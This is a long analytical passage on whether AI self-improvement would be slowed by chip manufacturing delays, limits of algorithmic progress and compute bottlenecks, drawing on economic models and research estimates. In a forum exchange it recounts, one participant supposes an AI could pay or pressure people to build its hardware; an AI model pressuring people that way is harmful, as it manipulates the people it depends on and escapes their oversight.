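For the growth rate, they used 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is how fast the number of transistors on a chip had grown since 1971. At that rate, the number doubles every two years. To get the effective number of researchers, they divided the total research spending of more than thirty chip makers and equipment makers by the average wage of a highly educated worker.

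By 2014, research effort had risen 18-fold while growth stayed about the same. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. It fell by a factor of 8 on Bloom and colleagues' most conservative measure.

Chip makers do research for purposes other than fitting more transistors on a chip, such as saving power, and this may make them look less productive than they are. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, considers this a fair complaint but doubts that it explains the measured fall in productivity. For productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at fitting in more transistors would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015.

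The industry's research spending has continued to rise. Semiconductor Digest (2022) put it at $71.4 billion in 2021. TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) reports that Intel spent $16.0 billion in 2023, 16% of the total, which implies a total of about $100 billion. The two totals may not cover exactly the same companies.

Meanwhile, the gains have become smaller. TSMC expects A14 to fit close to 20% more into the same area than N2 does, and to use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. The two processes are about three years apart, and at the old pace of Moore's Law the number of transistors would have almost tripled in that time. Companies can still put more transistors into a package by adding more dies, as Nvidia did with the B200, but that uses more silicon and therefore more factory capacity.

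None of this proves that progress is about to end. Colvin (2024) recalls in *The creator of Moore's law said it couldn't 'continue forever'* that some experts expected the limit in 2010 and others in 2020, and that chip makers got past both dates with inventions such as EUV lithography.

The 18-fold increase in research effort also looks less discouraging when compared with the growth in output. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Forethought gives a similar figure for computing power per dollar. Any figure above one is enough for a feedback loop to accelerate.

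However, the historical input was money, which paid for test wafers and machines as well as researchers. AI would multiply the researchers' thinking much more easily than the test wafers. Forethought expects a lower return when only the thinking increases, though probably still above one doubling. Given A14's modest gains, the margin may be smaller than the historical average suggests.

### A calendar from design to deployment

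Suppose a company designs a new AI chip for an existing process and factory. The design takes 18 months. The first wafers take four months and their packaging takes one. Engineers then test the chips for three months, find a fault, as they usually do, and wait four months for corrected wafers. Production takes another year to reach high volume, the low end of Wei's range, and the company installs the chips in data centres as they arrive. The whole project takes three and a half years, about as long as OpenAI's Jalapeño took.

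The table applies Amdahl's law to this project, first assuming that AI does the design in a tenth of the time, and then that every later stage also takes a third less time.

| Stage | Months now | Design time cut to a tenth | Manufacturing also a third shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design up to tape-out | 18 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| First wafers and packaging | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Testing and corrected wafers | 7 | 7 | 4.7 |
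| Ramp and installation | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 42 | 25.8 | 17.8 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Making the design ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast, and even instant design would make it only 1.75 times as fast. Once design takes less than two months, manufacturing takes up nearly all of the project's time, so any further speedup depends almost entirely on the factory.

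A one-third reduction in manufacturing time is ambitious but plausible. The project waits for wafers three times: for the first version, for the corrected one and at the start of production. If all wafers took 50 days instead of 120, as Rapidus hopes, the project would save 210 days, or about seven of the eight months in the table.

For a chip that needs a new process and a new factory, Wei's estimate of five to seven years already includes that work. Customers design their chips while TSMC is still developing the process and preparing its capacity. If the whole programme takes six years and the design is ready before the factory, cutting design time to a tenth saves no time. Shortening the process and factory work by a third still leaves four years.

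These calculations support the premise about fixed times, though "fixed" is too strong. Some of the waiting comes from queues, permits and cautious schedules, which companies can shorten. But AI would have to shorten them step by step, across many companies, and a better chip design alone would not do that.

### Existing chips, more money and robots

One reply is that AI companies already have a large stock of chips and can improve the software that runs on them. The stock is also growing fast. TSMC expects its revenue from AI chips to grow by 55 to 60% a year between 2024 and 2029. If the number of chips made grew by 55% a year, those made in the latest year would always be about 35% of all chips made so far. Factories would therefore add a lot of computing power even if nobody improved the design. But even if a better design took over all production overnight, it would make up only about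 a third of the stock a year later.

Investment can also ease a bottleneck. TSMC spent $101 billion on factories and equipment in three years, then planned to spend $60 to 64 billion in 2026. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that TSMC is doubling the pace at which it adds advanced capacity. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* reports that the company is building or converting nine factory phases a year, up from four or five. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre chips, which avoids waiting for a new factory.

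Money has also shortened a few delays. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that the company moved the date up from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner. Mostly, though, investment produces more chips later. Wei said in January that the money TSMC spent in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. The spending was meant to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. An AI system that earned a trillion dollars would face much the same wait, unless it bought existing chips or factories.

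Robots might build factories faster by working day and night in large numbers, and the differences between countries suggest that faster construction is possible. But construction is only one part of the schedule. If robots could put up and equip a factory in one year instead of two or three, Wei's five to seven years would fall to between four and five, assuming that none of the stages overlap. The robots would also have to be built first, and making millions of them would itself require factories, motors and chips.

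In the older forum debates, one commenter similarly argued that a self-improving system has to build its next version as well as design it, and that an automated chip factory would have to build far more than chips, because it would need robots able to construct and repair the factory itself. The commenter also doubted that a merely superhuman AI could get all the details right without costly mistakes, since it would lack many relevant facts. Another participant suggested that the AI could pay or pressure people to build the hardware. The first commenter replied that this would put people back into the process, with years between improvements.

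The dependence of chip factories on other industries is a strong objection to the idea that an AI system could soon run a chip industry on its own. A modern chip factory needs specialised machines, very pure chemicals, gases such as helium and a steady supply of electricity, each from an industry with its own factories. But AI doesn't need to replace all of these industries to speed them up. People could go on building factories while AI chose the experiments, scheduled the wafers and redesigned the machines. The cycle would still take years at first, but fewer than it does now.

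### A take-off driven by software

The other participant in that exchange gave the more basic answer that the early improvements would probably all be in software, and that hardware improvements could wait until the system was intelligent enough to make them simple. The commenter asked how anyone could know that software had so much room to improve, since it would eventually reach the limits of the hardware.

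The manufacturing delays cannot settle that question, but their effect on the take-off depends on the answer. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. If software alone could carry AI from human level to far beyond it within a year, the take-off would be over before a chip the AI designed at the start reached high-volume production, even on the fastest calendar in the table. The AI would have to work with the chips that companies already owned or had on order. Slow factories would then affect the take-off mainly by limiting the computing power available for training and experiments.

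If software progress soon slows without better hardware, chip factories will limit how fast AI can improve. Each new generation of chips would take at least about a year and a half, even with fast design and faster manufacturing, and four years or more if it needed a new manufacturing process. Progress could still speed up from one generation to the next as AI found ways to shorten the work, but a take-off could not happen in months.

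## Whether better AI software depends on new network architectures

Software can improve without new factories, but it may still depend on new inventions. According to the software version of the argument for slow improvement, AI can't get much better until a successor to the transformer is found, and until then an early AI system that could only tune and debug would add little. There is some evidence to test this against, because researchers have tried to measure how much AI software has improved and which changes were responsible.

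### The size of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means gains in capability from better methods rather than more compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute is needed to train a model to a given level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training a network to match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019.

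Language models are harder to compare over many years, because new models soon get nearly everything right on the old tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores gives every model a value of C, including models that never took the same test.

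A second formula separates compute from methods:

C = k ln F + b

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The estimates of k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

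The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of k. The first two LLaMA families give fivefold and fourfold progress a year, the third gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates nearly tenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the method resembles the way economists measure productivity. They work out how much growth labour and capital explain, and credit the remainder to technology. The remainder therefore includes anything nobody measured, such as better training data in the case of AI.

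Still, evidence from inside one company supports the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes the reinforcement learning after the main training run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a reply there notes that the largest models may be exceptions.

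Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If they are right, a leading model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations in 2026 used less than five times as much compute, while three years of sixfold algorithmic progress a year would amount to a factor of 216. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is compatible with his other claim because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

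### The transformer's share

One study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to identify the inventions responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, but at first could not account for most of the gain.

They began with ablations, removing an improvement from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Most of the changes they tested, such as newer ways to encode the position of a word, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave an estimate that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that language researchers used before the transformer, but the measured figure was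 7.9. Even with published estimates added for changes they had not tested, such as better data, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

Their proposed explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. To reach an easy target loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much.

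The reason lies in the shape of the curves. A model's loss, minus a floor that no model can get below, falls roughly in proportion to a power of compute, C^(−α) for the transformer and C^(−β) for the LSTM. If α is larger than β, then the amount of compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C grows as C^(α/β), and its disadvantage grows as

C^(α/β − 1)

Even a small difference between the exponents produces a large gap when compute is large enough. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gap.

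The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. A 2020 paper led by Kaplan had recommended spending most extra compute on model size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share, comparing logarithms |
|---|---|---|
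| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

This appears to strongly support the idea that better AI software needs new architectures, since one architecture accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain. The exact share is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating curves for tiny models over several powers of ten. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way, the two large changes still accounted for most of the total.

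A more serious difficulty is that much of the measured progress since the transformer was published in 2017 came from training that same architecture with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger modern transformers. The methods used in these models seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. So the history shows how valuable a new architecture can be, but not that developers needed a new one every few years.

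*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, an AI system that made a great leap in algorithms would have to wait for more chips before its successors became much more capable. Hardware would then limit the speed of the take-off, as in the original hardware premise, though for a different reason.

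*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on a forum post, lists many methods from recent open models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. These include networks with hundreds of specialised parts of which only a few are active at once, compressed memory for earlier text, and training that predicts several words ahead. The list is a fair reminder that their study stops at 2023. But the list doesn't measure how much each method adds, and in the ablations most changes of this kind added little.

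### Data and later training

People who think many modest improvements are enough can point first to data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. They found that better text had made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

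Most of the improvement in the training text came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. The 2019 collection held pages that enough Reddit users had voted for, while the pages in the 2025 collection were chosen by a program trained to predict which ones would improve a model.

The two factors multiply to 44, but the 2025 recipe and text together were only about 15 times as efficient as those of 2019. As in the ablations, the gains overlap. Patel and Han also doubt that the factor of 3.7 captures the value of the recipes. Many of these changes let developers train much larger models without the process becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that tests on small models can't reveal. And careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

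The choice of measure also affects the answer. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Another forum comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, objects that better data shows up more clearly in performance on tasks. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the same point by comparing the older Llama 2 with the newer Qwen3. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages and is probably better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. Qwen3 learned from vast amounts of artificial mathematics and code, and does better on the tests that people care about. Part of the apparent improvement in algorithms therefore comes from better training data.

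Neither study covers training after the model has learned to predict text, which developers call post-training. In this stage, reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems, often by reasoning at length before it answers. Kaplan compared the loss of several models before this stage with their later scores on a combined index of capability, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

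| Model | Loss before post-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text but still scored below o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but scored 130 and 140.

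In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi judges that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to these methods. Teaching models to reason was an important new idea, but it changed how developers trained their networks and did not require a new kind of network.

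AI software has therefore improved without a successor to the transformer, at least since 2018. The gains came from some large ideas about training and many smaller improvements. An early AI system could contribute smaller improvements even if it never produced a large idea.

### Neural architecture search

Researchers began trying to automate network design before language models could write useful code. A neural architecture search has three parts. People first define a search space, the set of networks the program can test. An evaluator then trains a candidate and measures its accuracy. A selection method uses the results to choose which candidates to try next.

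In a common version, the program designs a small module called a cell and stacks copies of it to make the whole network. Suppose a cell has four steps, and each step takes two earlier results and applies one of seven operations to each. There are 180 ways to choose the inputs and about 5.8 million ways to choose the operations, for roughly a billion possible cells.

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to select architectures. One network wrote descriptions of others, and the accuracy of each new network was the reward. They trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors and found one that recognised small images about as well as the best networks people had designed. Later methods needed far less computation because they trained one big network that contained all the candidates as parts, rather than training each candidate from scratch.

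In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested whether the selection method mattered by combining this shared training with random choice. On a standard set of images, the best networks from their random search had an average error of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS, a leading method. The difference was about as large as the variation between repeated runs of one method.

Random search did so well because people had already made most of the important design choices when they set up the search space. They had chosen operations known to work on images, the way cells connect and the procedure for training the final network. Almost any combination of these gave a decent result, so a cleverer search method could improve little on random search. A search also cannot find anything outside its space. The early searches for language networks looked for better ways to combine each new word with a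 stored summary of the text so far, so they could not have found the transformer, which compares words with one another directly.

These searches fail the test of creativity that separated ArchAgent's mechanisms from tuning, but they were still useful. Another team at Google used one such search to find the starting design for EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured.

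### AlphaEvolve

Language models can change any line of a program, so they removed the need for a fixed set of operations. AlphaEvolve, the system behind ArchAgent's cache policies, dates from May 2025. It stores programs and their automatic test scores in a database, and each prompt gives the language model some of these programs to edit. The database keeps varied programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't only try small variations of one early success.

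Google reported that a rule AlphaEvolve wrote for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also reported that a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications made that part of Gemini's training 23% faster and cut the total training time by 1%, and that another common operation in transformers ran up to 32.5% faster.

The gap between 23% and 1% is another example of Amdahl's law, and implies that the improved step took up only about a twentieth of the training time. It would take about 180 successive improvements of 1% to match one year of sixfold algorithmic progress. None of these savings involved a new network architecture. They are valuable to a company of Google's size, but an early AI system could make improvements of this kind even if the argument for slow progress is correct.

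### AI systems that design and train networks

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, built one of the simplest systems that runs its own training experiments. As *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes it, a language model edits the code that trains a small model, runs the code for five minutes on one processor and measures the loss. It keeps the change if the loss improved and otherwise restores the old code. The language model can alter the network, the training method or anything else in the file, so it has far more possible changes to try than the earlier searches had. But the five-minute limit favours changes that help quickly.

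In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Yixiu Liu and colleagues described a more ambitious system that concentrated on architectures. Language models proposed new versions of linear attention, which takes less computation than the transformer's comparison of every word with every other. The system wrote the code, trained the networks and used the results to choose its next ideas. It ran 1,773 experiments, using 20,000 hours of processor time, and found 106 designs that Liu and colleagues considered better than the best existing ones.

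The paper's title overstates its results. The first tests used networks of about 20 million parameters and the later ones about 340 million, which is tiny compared with leading models. The new designs were only slightly better than those made by people. Part of each design's score came from another language model's opinion of it, which is a weak test of quality. Many of the winners rearranged familiar components, such as gates that control how much information passes through. The results are useful evidence that AI can run the whole research loop, but they provide no evidence that it has found an advance comparable to the transformer.

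*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) gives AI systems nine goals for making language models more efficient while keeping their quality above a set level. Discoveries made for one goal could serve as starting points for another, and a program that combined selected ideas improved the model's quality. This suggests that small findings can add up across experiments. However, the benchmark is not designed to measure scientific novelty.

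The most capable systems are used inside AI companies, which publish few details. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent models. He doesn't say what the contributions were, so they could be new mechanisms or good settings for old ones. He attributes the rapid fall in the models' loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

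Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot complete some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days. But they also cite cases in which AI systems predicted better than experts which research ideas would work, so an AI system can evidently have good scientific judgement and still fail at debugging.

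### Mathematics as a test of creativity

The premise that an early AI system would lack creativity is easier to test in mathematics, where people agree on which problems are hard and what counts as a solution. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

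The problem concerns linear operators, which generalise the rotations and stretches of ordinary geometry. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has at least one direction in which it only scales vectors. The line in that direction is an invariant subspace, because the operator maps it into itself. With infinitely many dimensions, an operator need not have such a direction. For example, the operator that shifts every number in an infinite list one place to the right and puts a zero in front has no such direction. It still has an invariant subspace, because it maps lists that begin with zero to lists that also begin with zero.

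Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

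Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed such operators on other kinds of spaces by the 1980s, so the idea of looking for a counterexample was not new. But specialists had known about those constructions for forty years without finding one for a Hilbert space. The result also meets both parts of the creativity test, because nobody had supplied the operator or a list of settings that would produce it, and the search could not influence the proof checkers.

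Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, with Alpöge guiding much of the approach. We can no longer reasonably assume that AI must lack creativity until long after it becomes useful for research.

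Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, perhaps as soon as 2027, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. The transformer is an encouraging example, since its main components can be described briefly and its mathematics is elementary.

### Why architectures are harder to check than proofs

A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, is correct if Lean's checker accepts every step. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, and Lean's community certified it the day after its release. An AI system can therefore try many approaches, discard the failures with little effort and be sure when one succeeds.

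Nothing like this exists for a network architecture. To test a design, researchers have to train the network, and the result depends on its size, the data and many settings. A good design can fail because nobody found the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues mention a simple training method that researchers long considered unsuitable for transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

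Small experiments can also rank designs in the wrong order. Suppose a new architecture needs twice as much compute as a transformer at 10¹⁷ operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute:

| Training compute | Efficiency compared with a transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| 10²¹ | 2 |
| 10²³ | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | 8 |

A search that tested it only at 10¹⁷ operations would discard an eightfold improvement. The numbers are invented, but Gundlach and colleagues warn of this possibility, and the problem would affect new architectures much more than small adjustments. In their experiments, the early and modern versions of the transformer improved at nearly the same rate with compute, whereas LSTMs improved more slowly.

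The obvious remedy is to test each design at several small sizes and extrapolate the results to larger ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models. But the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text was based on this kind of extrapolation, and it was wrong partly because the models tested were too small. The field took two years to correct it, even though it had plenty of creative people.

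Some software improvements are easier to test than others. Checking whether a new way to multiply matrices is faster takes seconds. Researchers can often compare two ways of filtering text by training small models, and Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers would be well suited to this. Finding out whether a new architecture is better than the transformer could require many expensive training runs. Without compute for those runs, even a highly inventive AI system would improve its software mostly through better data, better training and faster code. Those sources have been enough for rapid progress since 2018, but filtering a finite supply of text can yield only limited gains.

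## How much AI speeds up AI research on fixed hardware

A take-off driven by software would have to happen mostly on chips companies already own. More capable AI can supply more thinking, but researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes compute. A company that suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but no more processors would soon have a long queue of untested ideas. How much faster its research went would depend on how well extra thinking could make up for the experiments it couldn't run.

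### Complements and substitutes

Economists describe such trade-offs with a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs produces. Let L be the cognitive labour that goes into research, from people and AI together, K the compute available for experiments, and F the resulting pace of research. A common formula, which assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, is

F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

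The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps F however much labour the company adds. If σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), and F has no cap.

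Suppose that both inputs equal 1 today, that γ is 0.5, and that labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 30.25

The same increase in labour therefore doubles the pace of research in one case and makes it thirty times as fast in the other. The calculation for 0.5 is Amdahl's law again, where half of the work runs a hundred times as fast and the other half runs no faster.

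| Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 25,000 | None |

The table slightly overstates the speedup, because the AIs doing the research also need processors. If they took half of the company's compute away from experiments, research would still be 29 times as fast with an elasticity of 2, but no faster with an elasticity of 0.5. Companies already have to divide their compute between AI labour and experiments. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

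### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies had bought. They collected 27 yearly observations, dated between 2014 and 2024, for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Headcounts came from a business database. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the processors each company was probably using.

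If companies minimise their costs, the formula implies

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so the elasticity is the slope of a line through the data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and companies used much more of it per employee. The slope was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried another version of the estimate, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the leading models. They replaced compute with the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run, calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it used to train its models. The elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

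The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price falls are substituting it for other things, but if they do so as its price rises, they probably can't do without it.

The estimate near zero has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this in effect holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. Another estimate is that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments took 90%. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed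 the same, but estimates this far apart for a single company and year give little reason to assume that it did.

The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and pricing compute another way lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would mean that labour and compute are weak complements. The study has 27 observations and its inputs involve a lot of guesswork, so it is more useful for showing what to measure than for choosing between the rows of the table.

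### Whether thinking can replace experiments

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, responds to the objection that limited compute would hold back software progress. Critics at Epoch AI had used an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that, with compute and research labor weighted equally (γ = 0.5), this would limit software progress to about six times its present pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. The economic estimates he had heard of imply ceilings from 2 to about 100 times the present pace.

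Davidson gives three reasons to distrust these figures. The studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas a take-off would change it by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best. Finally, elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, because businesses reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Reorganising a factory takes years, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might adapt in days or weeks.

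He also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same processors can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A critic can reply that only experiments near the size of the leading models are informative, and that a company can't run more of those. But over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

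This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero. It is weaker evidence about research on fixed hardware, because researchers had more compute for small experiments in each of those years. The answer probably also varies with the kind of research, since small tests are less reliable for new network architectures than for data or code.

Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible because a large supply of good researchers could shrink experiments, design them better and stop the failures early. His best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Within this range, he expects compute to make little difference until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula suggests it would matter sooner. With a thousand times the labour, research would run about 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1.

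Davidson's ceilings also depend on γ, which he sets at 0.5 for convenience. If companies minimise their costs, γ should equal the initial share of research spending that goes to compute. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put γ nearer two thirds. That would lower the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 from 32 to less than 8. Either the elasticity is closer to 1 than the bottom of Davidson's range, or a ceiling below 10 is less implausible than he thinks.

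After allowing for the limits on compute, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### A threshold for acceleration

Whitfill and Wu later joined Tom Cunningham and six other economists in writing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which approaches the problem from the other end. They ask how useful each improvement in AI would have to be for progress to go on accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. Their condition is

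a × b × c > 1

Here a is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, so a is 1. The response of capability to better algorithms, c, is about 6.5 on Epoch AI's index of capability. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index is b. For the product of a, b and c to exceed 1, b has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

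Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 on the index, so to meet the threshold, adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. They assume that AI gave Anthropic's engineers almost no benefit in February 2025 and made them four times as productive by 2026, while the index rose by 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the total gain would have been roughly tenfold.

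This margin is comfortable if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as estimated in 2024. If it improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues later estimated, a rises to 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9.4%, barely above where AI is estimated to be now. If it improves tenfold, another figure Cunningham and colleagues list, AI would already have passed the threshold.

Other errors probably go the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and labour is only one part of research effort. If AI had made research effort only 1.9 times as large, b would be about 4%. In a 2026 note for their employer, the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

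Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that part tenfold, training becomes 1.8 times as efficient overall. Further improvements to that part can't raise the total gain above twofold until somebody also improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, since AI will probably help most with tasks that are quick to check.

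### Measurements inside AI companies

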